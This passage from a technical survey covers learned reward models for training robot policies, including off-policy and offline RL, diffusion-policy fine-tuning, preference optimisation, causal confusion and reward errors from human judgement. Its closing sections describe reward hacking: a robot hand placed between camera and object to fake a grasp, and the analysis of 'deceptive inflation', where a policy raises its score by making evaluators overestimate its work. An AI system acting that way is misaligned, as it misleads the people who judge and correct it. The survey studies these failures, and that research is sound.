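which is the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for whatever the current policy would do next. The target needs only that one step, so it doesn't matter which policy originally took the action. The policy then shifts towards actions with high $Q$, and a rollout from the first hour of practice can still help much later.

Learned rewards stored in the buffer go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a dropped plate, and annotators then marked several drops as bad. The updated model gives 0.2, but the buffer still holds 0.8, so the policy would keep learning to drop plates. PEBBLE solves this by running the updated reward model over the whole buffer and overwriting the old rewards, which takes computing time but no robot time. According to *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues), PEBBLE also replaced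 PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, to learn more from each trial.

Off-policy training can also introduce errors because the target includes a value estimate for an action that the robot may never have tried in that state. The policy picks actions with high estimates, including overestimates. If the reward model also overrates the action, the two errors add up.

Bai and colleagues make two changes to counter this:

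- They soften each label from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, like the 95% correction described earlier. With hard labels, widening the gap between two clips' totals always lowers the loss. With soft labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.9 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.
- They train a second, more cautious $Q$ network using only actions in the buffer, and add a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the actions this network rates highly.

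On six simulated tasks, their method averaged 94% of the score that SAC achieved with the true reward, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. Each task used between 100 and 4,000 labels, which came from a program that never made mistakes.

### Policies that turn noise into motion

Many recent robot arms run a *diffusion policy*. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several denoising steps, guided by the camera images, until they form a short sequence of movements. This suits imitation because there are often several good ways to do a task, such as reaching around a cup from the left or the right. Averaging the two routes would send the gripper into the cup, but a diffusion policy can take either one, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

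PPO, however, requires the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took. Many different paths through the denoising steps can end in the same movement, and adding up all their probabilities is impractical. A method called DPPO avoids the sum by treating each denoising step as a decision. Each step adds a little random noise to the network's output, so the probability of the result can be calculated with the formula for a bell curve. If the policy uses ten denoising steps, one movement becomes ten decisions. Only the last decision moves the robot and earns a reward, but PPO uses that reward to adjust all ten.

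DPPO changes the weights of the diffusion policy itself, so the policy can learn movements it would almost never have produced before. Engineers can reduce the computation by training only the last few denoising steps. Like PPO, the method still needs fresh rollouts.

DSRL (diffusion steering via reinforcement learning) leaves the diffusion policy frozen and trains a small extra network to choose the policy's starting noise. If the denoising steps add no randomness, the camera images and the starting noise together determine the movement. For example, when an arm has to put a bowl on a table, some starting noise may send it to the bowl and other noise to a nearby cup. The extra network learns which noise earns more reward when the camera shows that scene.

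The extra network is small and can learn off-policy, so it needs relatively little practice. The frozen policy still produces every movement, so the arm mostly moves in ways it learned from demonstrations, as long as the noise stays within its usual range. But DSRL can't teach a gentle landing if no starting noise produces one.

Two teams used DSRL to test their reward models on physical arms. In *Robometer*, the arm ran a general-purpose policy called π0, which, like a diffusion policy, turns noise into motion. The reward model scored progress and decided when each attempt had succeeded, and people only had to reset the scene. Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, used a different arm, the WidowX, and also ran the same training with a person awarding 1 for success and 0 for failure. They tested each policy 20 times.

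| Task | Source of reward | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a table | Robometer | 20% | 85% |
| Put a bowl on a table | RoboReward-4B | 20% | 55% |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | Robometer | 20% | 70% |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | RoboReward-4B | 20% | 20% |
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Person | 5% | 75% |
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | RoboReward-8B | 5% | 50% |
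| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Pull out a drawer | Person | 10% | 90% |
| Pull out a drawer | RoboReward-8B | 10% | 80% |
| Pull out a drawer | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The bowl task took about 45 minutes and 10,000 steps. At that pace, Wu and colleagues' 768,000 PPO steps would take about 58 hours. According to *Robometer*, RoboReward-4B did worse because it often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt early.

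With only 20 tests, luck can affect the success rate a lot. On the bowl task, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate overlap, at roughly 64–95% for Robometer and 34–74% for RoboReward-4B. The improvement over the initial policy is much clearer, from 4 successes in 20 to 17.

The WidowX results also show how much errors in a reward model can reduce a policy's success rate. With everything else the same, replacing the person with RoboReward-8B lowered the final success rate by 25 points on the monkey task and 10 points on the drawer task. Using Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, lowered it far more.

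Having a person judge the attempts also took fairly little work here. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt lasted at most 70, so if most attempts ran to the limit, the person judged only about 90. If someone already has to reset the scene after every attempt, recording whether it succeeded adds little effort. An automatic reward model saves more work when training requires a reward at every step, or when one person supervises many robots.

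### Learning from recordings alone

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored rollouts and demonstrations, with no new practice by the robot. The reward model scores the recordings, and the algorithm uses those scores to search for a better policy than the one that produced the recordings. The robot is needed only to collect the recordings and test the resulting policy.

Overestimated actions are a bigger danger here, because the robot can't try them and correct the estimates. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) deals with this by never estimating the value of an action that isn't in the data. Along with $Q(s,a)$, it trains a network $V(s)$ to approximate the value of the better recorded actions in similar states, by penalising $V$ more for being too low than for being too high. At a typical setting of 0.9, the penalty for being too low is nine times as large. The policy then imitates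 the recorded actions, giving more weight to those where $Q$ exceeds $V$.

*Robometer* tests IQL on two tasks with the SO-101, a small arm that was not in the reward model's training data. IQL learned from recordings that mixed expert demonstrations with clumsy ones. With Robometer's scores as the reward, success rates were on average 2.4 times as high as with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward-4B and a reward for success alone.

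One likely reason is that Robometer gives a reward at every step. Training with it worked best at a discount factor of 0.9, at which a reward 50 steps away counts for only half a percent of its value. With that discount factor, a robot that receives a reward only at the end would get almost no signal about its first movements. A higher discount factor would preserve the signal but make the value estimates noisier.

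Lin and colleagues used an even simpler method for peeling with a knife. A person steered the arm through each peel, and an expert scored the whole peel from 0 to 9 and sorted each half-second piece of the recording into one of six thickness categories. The researchers combined these ratings into a reward for every step and trained a network to predict it. The network ranked pairs correctly more than 90% of the time on recordings it had not trained on.

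They then froze the imitation policy and trained a small network to add a correction to each of its actions. The network is trained to match the difference between the person's recorded action and the frozen policy's action. Each step is weighted in proportion to $e^{\beta r_t}$, so steps with higher reward count more. If $\beta$ is 2, a step with reward 0.9 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with reward 0.4. A second term in the loss keeps the corrections small.

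| Training method, with the same recordings | Apples peeled successfully | Potatoes peeled successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Weighted corrections | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Weighted corrections, thickness ratings only | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Weighted corrections, overall ratings only | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Retraining the whole policy instead of adding corrections | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
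| Weights from IQL | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five trials are too few to prove from success rate alone that the corrections beat plain imitation, but the average quality of the apple peels also rose from 3.8 to 7.1 out of 9. The IQL version used the same reward model as the successful one but could not peel anything, so a reward model that ranks peels well is not enough if the training method disturbs the delicate contact between blade and skin. Lin and colleagues think the corrections worked because they preserved the frozen policy's handling of that contact.

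Wu and colleagues ran larger tests of a related method on four real tasks. They recorded 60 rollouts per task and scored about ten frames from each. They duplicated the high-scoring rollouts, cut medium-scoring ones short just after their best moment, dropped the worst, and trained the policy to imitate what was left. They did this once with their own reward model and once with the standard Qwen3-VL.

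| Task | Before | After, own reward model | After, standard Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38% | 57% | 45% |
| Can onto a cube | 43% | 55% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 62% | 18% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8% | 88% | 95% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts. Standard Qwen3-VL did best on the tissue task but made the robot worse at two others, and the drawer success rate fell by more than half. Imitating selected recordings can make the robot worse even though it only copies things it has already done, because a poor reward model can select the wrong recordings.

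### Asking for a high score

A *reward-conditioned* policy learns from all the recordings instead of only the best ones. The reward model scores each recording, and the policy receives the score as an extra input while it learns to imitate the actions. For example, a recording in which the arm slams a plate down might get a carefulness score of 0.1, and one in which it sets the plate down gently might get 0.9. The policy learns which actions go with each score, and the user then sets the input to 0.9 to request careful behavior.

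Torne and colleagues trained a policy of this kind for table setting, with separate scores for qualities the annotators named. This lets a user change the robot's behaviour without retraining it, for example by asking it to work more carefully and more slowly.

Training is ordinary imitation, which is stable and needs no $Q$ network or further practice. But the recordings limit how carefully the policy can act. If every soft landing in the data was slow, the policy has no example to imitate when a user asks for both high care and high speed, and the arm might do anything. If a slammed plate is incorrectly given a care score of 0.9, the policy also learns to slam plates when the user asks for care.

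### Training on preferences directly

All these methods first turn preferences into a reward model and then use the model to train a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers developed for language models, does both at once. It relies on a mathematical result that links each reward function to the best policy under a KL penalty, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ in the same state, the loss is

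$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward. At first the policy equals $\pi_0$, so the predicted chance of the label is 50%. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred action and halves that of the other, the prediction rises to 80%.

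Pairs of actions from the same state are hard to collect on a robot. After dropping a plate, a robot can't return to the exact moment before and try something else, whereas a chatbot can easily write two answers to the same question.

Contrastive preference learning compares whole segments, which may start in different states. It assumes that people judge how close each action was to the best one available, instead of adding up reward as in the Bradley–Terry model of the earlier examples. Under a standard form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, this closeness is proportional to the log-probability of the action under the best policy. The predicted chance that a person prefers segment 1 is then

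$$\sigma\left(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \big[\log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) - \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)\big]\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences affect the choice. Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones. The assumption makes sense for a clip that opens with the plate already in place, since the arm gets no credit for that head start. But if annotators are in fact impressed by the plate, the method will credit whatever the arm happened to be doing.

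Another way around the problem is to label single actions as good or bad, without pairing them. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gets these labels from a person who watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The ten steps before the takeover count as bad, and the person's corrections and the robot's other actions count as good. Training raises $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for good actions and lowers it for bad ones, in each case relative to the current KL divergence from the initial policy.

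OpenVLA, the policy Xia and colleagues trained, outputs movements as discrete tokens. Neighbouring tokens may stand for almost the same movement, but an ordinary loss treats them as completely different. The method therefore also weights each example by how far the predicted movement was from the recorded one.

They compared methods on four simulated tasks, with 50 recordings from human-supervised runs of each:

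| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 40.5% |
| More imitation, including the corrections | 39.0% |
| DPO | 37.0% |
| KTO, an earlier method that uses good and bad labels | 43.5% |
| Their method | 48% |

The researchers tested their method on a real robot arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. Using 20 supervised recordings, the method raised the success rate from 65% to 85%, measured over 20 trials, while imitating the same recordings left it at 65%. When the researchers moved the stick to new positions, the method succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 25% for the initial policy.

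Staying close to the initial policy also helped the robot keep its old skills. In another simulated test, the researchers trained on a mix of original demonstrations and recordings from altered scenes. Imitating this data lowered success on the original tasks from 39.3% to 30.7%, while their method raised it to 45.3%.

Direct methods can still overoptimise. In DPO, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is a learned reward fitted to the same limited labels, and widening the gap in this reward between preferred and rejected actions always lowers the loss. Direct methods don't have the robot practise against a separate reward model, where it could discover new behaviour that the model overrates, but this also means they can't learn from unlabelled practice.

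The clearest evidence comes from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that as DPO and similar methods moved a model further from its starting point, the quality of its answers rose and then fell. Much the same happens with a separate reward model.

There is less evidence for robots. In tests by Xia and colleagues, DPO lowered the policy's success rate, and the drop was larger in altered scenes, from 21.3% to 14.0%. But the researchers made the rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own actions, so poor training data could explain the drop. They also reported only final success rates, so it's unclear whether the policy improved before it got worse.

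## Reward errors from sensors, features and training data

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately from the wrong features. If a robot sets plates down gently in exactly those recordings where it also lays the forks straight, a model that scores only the forks will predict the choices well, but a policy trained on it may drop the plates. The model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour instead of on what makes the behaviour good, which researchers call *causal confusion*.

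In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a very simple task in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square, and the water ripples until the agent stops. If every good recording shows the agent walking straight to the goal and stopping there, still water predicts success as well as being at the goal does. But an agent rewarded for still water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues trained each method five times on tasks like this, and each method's average score depended mostly on how many of its runs produced a reward for the wrong feature.

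### Accurate reward models, failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so a program could supply the preference labels.

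To get a mixture of good and bad behaviour, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and then replaced from 0% to 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories per task. Comparing every pair gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 labels, but these are less varied than one might expect from their number, since all the trajectories come from one expert with different amounts of noise. The researchers fitted a small neural network to the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories, and used it as the reward to train a policy for a million steps.

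| Task | Unseen labels predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A reward model's *held-out accuracy* is the share of unseen labels it predicts correctly. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where this accuracy is high but training on the model produces poor behaviour. Adding labels raised success on the Feeding task from 6% with 780 labels to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. Success on the other two tasks never exceeded 10%.

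Reinforcement learning is unreliable, so the researchers checked whether these failures occurred because training never found the behaviour that the reward model scored highest. They ran the reward model on both policies. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward but −27 under the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward averaged 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one. If reinforcement learning had been at fault, the policy trained on the true reward would have had the higher learned reward. Instead, training found behaviour that the reward model scored more than twice as high as good feeding, so the error was in the reward model. The other two tasks gave the same result.

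The check can also give the opposite result. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the reward model fitted to the full set of labels, while the policy trained on that reward model scored only 191. The reward model therefore ranked the better policy higher, but reinforcement learning failed to find it.

### How a wrong feature earns reward

The feeding robot's reward model received the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Take the front-to-back direction, and count positions in front of the mouth as negative and positions behind it as positive. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth on either side. But in nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, where the signed position and the negative of the distance are the same number. The distances here are only for illustration:

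| Spoon position | Negative of the distance | Signed position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm behind | −15 | +15 |

Comparisons among the first three rows cannot distinguish the two formulas. The network learned something close to the signed position, so its reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth. As a result, the policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The network still ranked spilling food below feeding, because the recordings contained many spills.

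In Reacher, the reward error came from irrelevant inputs. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the arm's effort, but the reward network also received the joints' angles and speeds. Fast-moving states happened to have slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly matters at ordinary speeds, but the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it so fast that the learned reward became very large.

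When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the Reacher policy improved drastically, and it got worse the more of them they left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use. Removing irrelevant inputs is also harder for a robot that works from camera images, because lighting or a tablecloth can't be deleted as easily as a column of joint speeds.

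Itch Scratching is difficult for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard, so success depends on a combination of measurements. The researchers tried more labels, larger networks, error-free labels and a cleaned-up set of inputs that still contained everything the true reward uses, but none of these produced a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply only when they gave the network an extra input that directly marked a successful scratch.

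Tien and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to expose errors like these with labels on the trained policy's own behaviour, since a label on a spinning arm would show that spinning is bad. They added comparisons from ten new rollouts in each of 50 rounds, but the policies still performed poorly even though held-out accuracy stayed high.

### Noisy labels

Errors in the labels made misidentification worse without making it easier to detect. Tien and colleagues used simulated labellers like those in *B-Pref*, including one that chooses randomly with Bradley–Terry probabilities and one that skips pairs in which both trajectories are poor. Reward models trained with either labeller were at least as accurate on the test pairs as the model trained with a perfect labeller, but the policies trained on them were far worse.

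The labeller with Bradley–Terry odds got less than 3% of the pairs wrong, so a few errors are enough to cause problems. Giving it more pairs to label seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of errors stayed about the same. In one comparison, reward models trained on more labels reached 99.5% accuracy on validation data but led to worse behaviour than models trained on fewer labels, which reached 98.5%.

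The result for the skipping labeller is surprising because such a labeller did no harm in the *B-Pref* tests. The difference may arise because the *B-Pref* labels came from the robot's latest rollouts, whereas Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of recordings. If a labeller skips all the bad pairs in a fixed set, the network gets little help in learning to distinguish bad behaviour from worse.

### What the reward model cannot observe

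The feeding robot's full inputs include how much food has reached the patient's mouth and how much is on the floor. Tien and colleagues hid both amounts from the reward model but kept them in the true reward that produced the labels.

| Reward used in training | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned, with food information | 97% |
| Learned, without food information | 4% |
| True reward, with a policy that cannot observe the food | 99% |

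When the reward model lacked information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The spilling came from this gap in the reward model, since the last row shows that a policy can feed someone well without observing the food, as long as the reward during training takes the food into account.

(The 97% is much higher than the 60% in the earlier table for the same task. The likely reason is a larger reward network, since Feeding with the full set of labels was the one case where larger networks steadily helped.)

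On real robots, the camera's position can hide just as much. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a successful run in which a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera. The wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and never showed the bottle opener going in. A policy trained with rewards from the wrist view would get almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

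A change of camera view can also shift the reward by smaller amounts. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) scored the same simulated rollouts from a second camera. Scores changed by 18.5% for ReWiND, a reward model that estimates progress from video, and by 3.2% for the paper's own model.

A camera can't show how firmly a gripper holds a gear, wherever it is placed. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that in a simulated gear-assembly run, a camera-based reward rose quickly, then levelled off once the gripper reached the gear, with most of the difficult work still to come. They trained another reward model to estimate progress from touch sensors on the robot's fingers, and its reward kept rising until the gear was in place. On a real arm, a policy trained offline with human success labels picked up a cube 37% of the time, and adding the touch-based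 reward raised this to 97%. However, the real-arm test had no camera-based reward for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from having a reward at every step, whatever the sensor.

People who label videos can't feel the grip either, so their labels contain no information about it. In the food experiment, by contrast, the labels did depend on the food, but the network could not model that dependence.

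### Close to the true reward in one place and far from it in another

In simulation, researchers can compare a learned reward with the true one directly, without going through a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure for this called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first removes any harmless additions of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of robot steps, and converts it to a distance:

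$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly apart from scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Two unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.707.

The result depends on which steps go into the calculation. Tien and colleagues measured the distance from learned to true reward twice, on the data used to fit the reward model and on the data from reinforcement learning. They did this for two sizes of network, and the formula turns their distances back into correlations:

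| Reward network | Distance on reward-training data | Distance on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 (correlation 0.89) | 0.598 (correlation 0.28) |
| Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 (correlation 0.91) | 0.707 (correlation 0.00) |

The larger network matches the true reward more closely on its training data, but its scores are uncorrelated with the true reward on the states that the policy visits.

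Gleave and colleagues proved a bound that helps to explain this. The true reward lost by optimising the wrong function is at most proportional to $K \cdot D$, where $D$ is the distance between the two reward functions. For every step, $K$ must be at least the ratio of how often the policy takes that step to how often it appears in the data. If a policy spends one step in a hundred on something that makes up one step in a million of the data, $K$ is at least 10,000, and the bound allows a large loss even when $D$ is small. The bound does not explain how training pushes a policy towards such rare steps.

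The gap between the two distances isn't always so wide. For the feeding robot with noisy labels, the distance rose only from 0.136 to 0.164, even though the noise made the policies much worse. With the food information hidden, the distance was already 0.684 on the reward-training data, so a check before policy training would have revealed the problem.

EPIC has its own weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage evaluates the learned reward outside its training data, where the values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, so a small distance does not reliably mean that two rewards lead to equally good behaviour. These objections make the exact distances uncertain, but they weaken the main finding less because the failed policies also support it.

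### Too few recordings of failure

The training data for the simulated reward models included examples of an arm flailing. Reward models for real robots learn mostly from successful demonstrations, because failures are hard to collect and people who publish data for imitation learning usually filter them out.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, a paper whose full title argues that good reward models need bad behaviour data, compared three reward models with human judgements of real robots:

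- ReWiND, which they trained on the Open X-Embodiment demonstrations, with altered copies of successful videos standing in for failures.
- GVL, a method that shows a general vision-language model the frames of a video in random order and asks it to score each one. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.
- Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned to predict progress. It also receives a picture of the finished task.

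The recordings came from 723 tasks in RoboArena, with two to six rollouts of each. RoboArena's evaluators had scored every rollout from 0 to 100. The researchers added up each model's rewards over a rollout and counted how often the totals put two rollouts in the same order as the human scores, which guessing would do half the time.

| Type of task | Agreement with human order |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72–0.77 |
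| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools | 0.52–0.62 |

On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, the weakest of the three was barely better than chance. The figures for the harder tasks are less certain, since only 47 tasks involved tools and 30 involved pouring, compared with 427 that involved picking and placing. Adding up rewards may also favour slow rollouts, because their totals include more steps.

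Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward bad behaviour. The rankings alone can't establish this, because a model that scored everything too low could get the order just as wrong, but individual videos give better support. In one, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, and all three models still give high rewards. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, report a more blatant error in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt at opening a drawer, even though the drawer never opened.

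In successful demonstrations, a lid approaching the table nearly always means that the task is going well. A model can fit these demonstrations well without learning to detect what else the lid touched, much as the feeding robot's reward model could fit its training data without learning what happens behind a head. Playing successful videos backwards doesn't teach this either, because they contain no collisions or spills. *DenseReward* (2026) addresses the problem by generating new trajectories that contain collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects.

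Missing sensor data is a competing explanation, since a model without touch or sound may miss things that people notice. Tian and colleagues reply that humans judge these behaviours accurately without force or touch readings. This is convincing for the spilled nuts, which are plainly visible, but less so for a weak grip or a hard landing, where a person near the robot may hear or see things that the recording leaves out.

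### What real failures improved

To test whether failures would help, Tian and colleagues put examples into GVL's prompt, which requires no retraining. They tried three versions:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures | No significant improvement |
| Descriptions with real failure videos | About 8% better on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, no improvement on the hardest |
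| Descriptions, videos and a reward for each moment of the failure | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

RoboArena has no moment-by-moment rewards, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of rollouts ten times. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference and put the scores for the worse rollout in GVL's prompt as an example. With such an example, GVL sharply lowered its reward at the moment a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper.

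The test covers only one prompted model, and the examples came from the same tasks as the test. The researchers also used human preferences from those tasks to choose the moment-by-moment rewards, so the improvement may be smaller on a new task. They did not train a policy, and Tien and colleagues' results show that a better ranking may do little to improve the resulting behaviour.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) trained policies on a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned Robometer on failures from four sources: a person guiding the arm through mistakes, the robot's own failed rollouts, people making mistakes with their own hands, and a simulated copy of the scene. They used each version as a reward for DSRL, alongside a human label for success, and tested every policy 20 times on each of three tasks.

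With the original Robometer, success averaged 40%. With versions fine-tuned on only five or ten recordings per task, it averaged between 60% and 73%. The original failed most clearly at stacking cups, where training with it lowered the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked, and Robometer estimated the task as about half done before the robot had moved anything. On a failed attempt at pouring, it scored the cup's motion 0.77, while a person scored it 0.4.

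More failures did not always help. On a separate set of human-scored videos, Robometer did worse after fine-tuning on twenty of the robot's own rollouts per task than with no fine-tuning. Training also ran longer on larger sets, so the longer training, rather than the amount of data, may be the cause. GVL's results, this time with the older GPT-4o, barely changed when Thiruvenkadam and colleagues put failures in its prompt, so the earlier prompting result may not apply widely.

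How a reward model uses failures can also affect the policies trained with it. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated trajectories, 85,969 of them failures, and trained two reward models on an annotated subset. Both learned to predict progress and success, but one also learned to recognise types of failure, such as a lost grip, and its reward subtracted a penalty for them. The researchers used each model to train policies with PPO on five simulated tasks, starting from a success rate of 38.0%. The rate rose to 50.6% with the model that recognised failure types and to 40.0% with the other, slightly less than the 40.8% reached with the simulator's own success signal. However, the model without failure types was slightly more accurate at predicting both progress and success.

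A reward model may be able to detect mistakes without being trained on recorded failures. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, train one on successful demonstrations alone. The model predicts how the scene should change next if the task is going well, and the reward depends on how closely the actual change matches that prediction in direction and size. If a lid hits a bowl, the reward could then fall because the bowl moved when it shouldn't have, even if the training data included no collisions. They report less reward hacking and better policies, including on a real robot.

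## Reward errors from human judgement and differing users

A reward model can reward the wrong behaviour even when the robot has good sensors, the training data includes many recorded failures, and the model agrees perfectly with its labels. Each label is one person's answer to one question about one video. The video may not show something that matters, the question may have no clear answer, and another user might have answered differently.

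### Judging from one camera

When OpenAI announced its 2017 work on learning from comparisons, it described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. From a single viewpoint, a hand in front of a ball can look almost the same as a hand closed around it. Annotators preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and the reward model learned that preference correctly. To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

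More labels from the same camera would not have exposed the problem, because every annotator would have seen the same misleading view. People can find some random errors, like those in Tien and colleagues' noisy-label experiments, by checking each other's work, because these errors vary from one answer to the next. According to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, repeated rounds of feedback let a person spot and correct undesired behaviour. This only works if the person can recognise the behaviour in a clip of one or two seconds.

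Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a person sees only some observations $o$ of a trajectory $\tau$ and has beliefs $B(\tau \mid o)$ about what really happened. The person then judges the clip by the reward they expect it to have earned:

$$\hat R(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, R(\tau)$$

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. In the early recordings, nine out of ten clips in which the hand covers the ball show a real grasp, so annotators reasonably value such clips at 0.9. When the hand grasps the ball from the side, the fingers are hard to see, and annotators value the clip at 0.6. The robot then earns more for hovering in front of the ball, which is worth 0, than for a real side grasp, which is worth 1. The 0.9 estimate was right for the early recordings, but it becomes wrong once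 the robot hovers every time.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy raises its score by making people overestimate what it did. *Overjustification* is when a policy gives up some true reward to stop people underestimating it. For example, a robot arm might take twice as long to set the table because it holds every cup up to the camera before putting it down. Under their assumptions, if perfect training on such feedback produces a policy that is worse than the best one, it must show at least one of these faults.

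### Total reward or quality of decisions

Even when people see everything, engineers can misread their choices. The usual form of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people judge by *regret*, which is how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done from where the clip began. If a clip starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$, and chance plays no part, its regret is

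$$V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from state $s$.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point at every step and gains 10 for setting down a plate, which ends the task. Clip A begins with the plate just above the right place. The arm hovers for three steps and then sets the plate down. Clip B begins six steps away from that place, and the arm takes four steps straight towards it before the clip ends.

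| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best total possible from the start | 9 | 4 |
| Reward earned during the clip | 6 | −4 |
| Best total still possible at the end | 0 | 8 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

A person who adds up reward prefers clip A because it shows the finished job, while a person who judges by regret prefers clip B because the arm wasted no time. In Knox and colleagues' study of people judging a simple simulated delivery task, regret predicted the choices better than total reward. Judging by regret is more demanding for annotators, though, because they need some idea of how well the robot could have done.

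Using the wrong assumption can be harmless. If people judge by regret and an engineer fits a sum of rewards to their labels, the reward model can learn a score of 0 for each best action and a negative score for anything worse. In the example, moving directly or setting the plate down scores 0, and hovering scores −1. A robot that maximises these scores still does the right thing. But, as in the earlier bowl example, the scores fit comparisons between clips of equal length just as well if the same constant is added to all of them. If every score is 2 points higher, hovering scores 1, and the robot can get a higher total by continuing to hover than by finishing.

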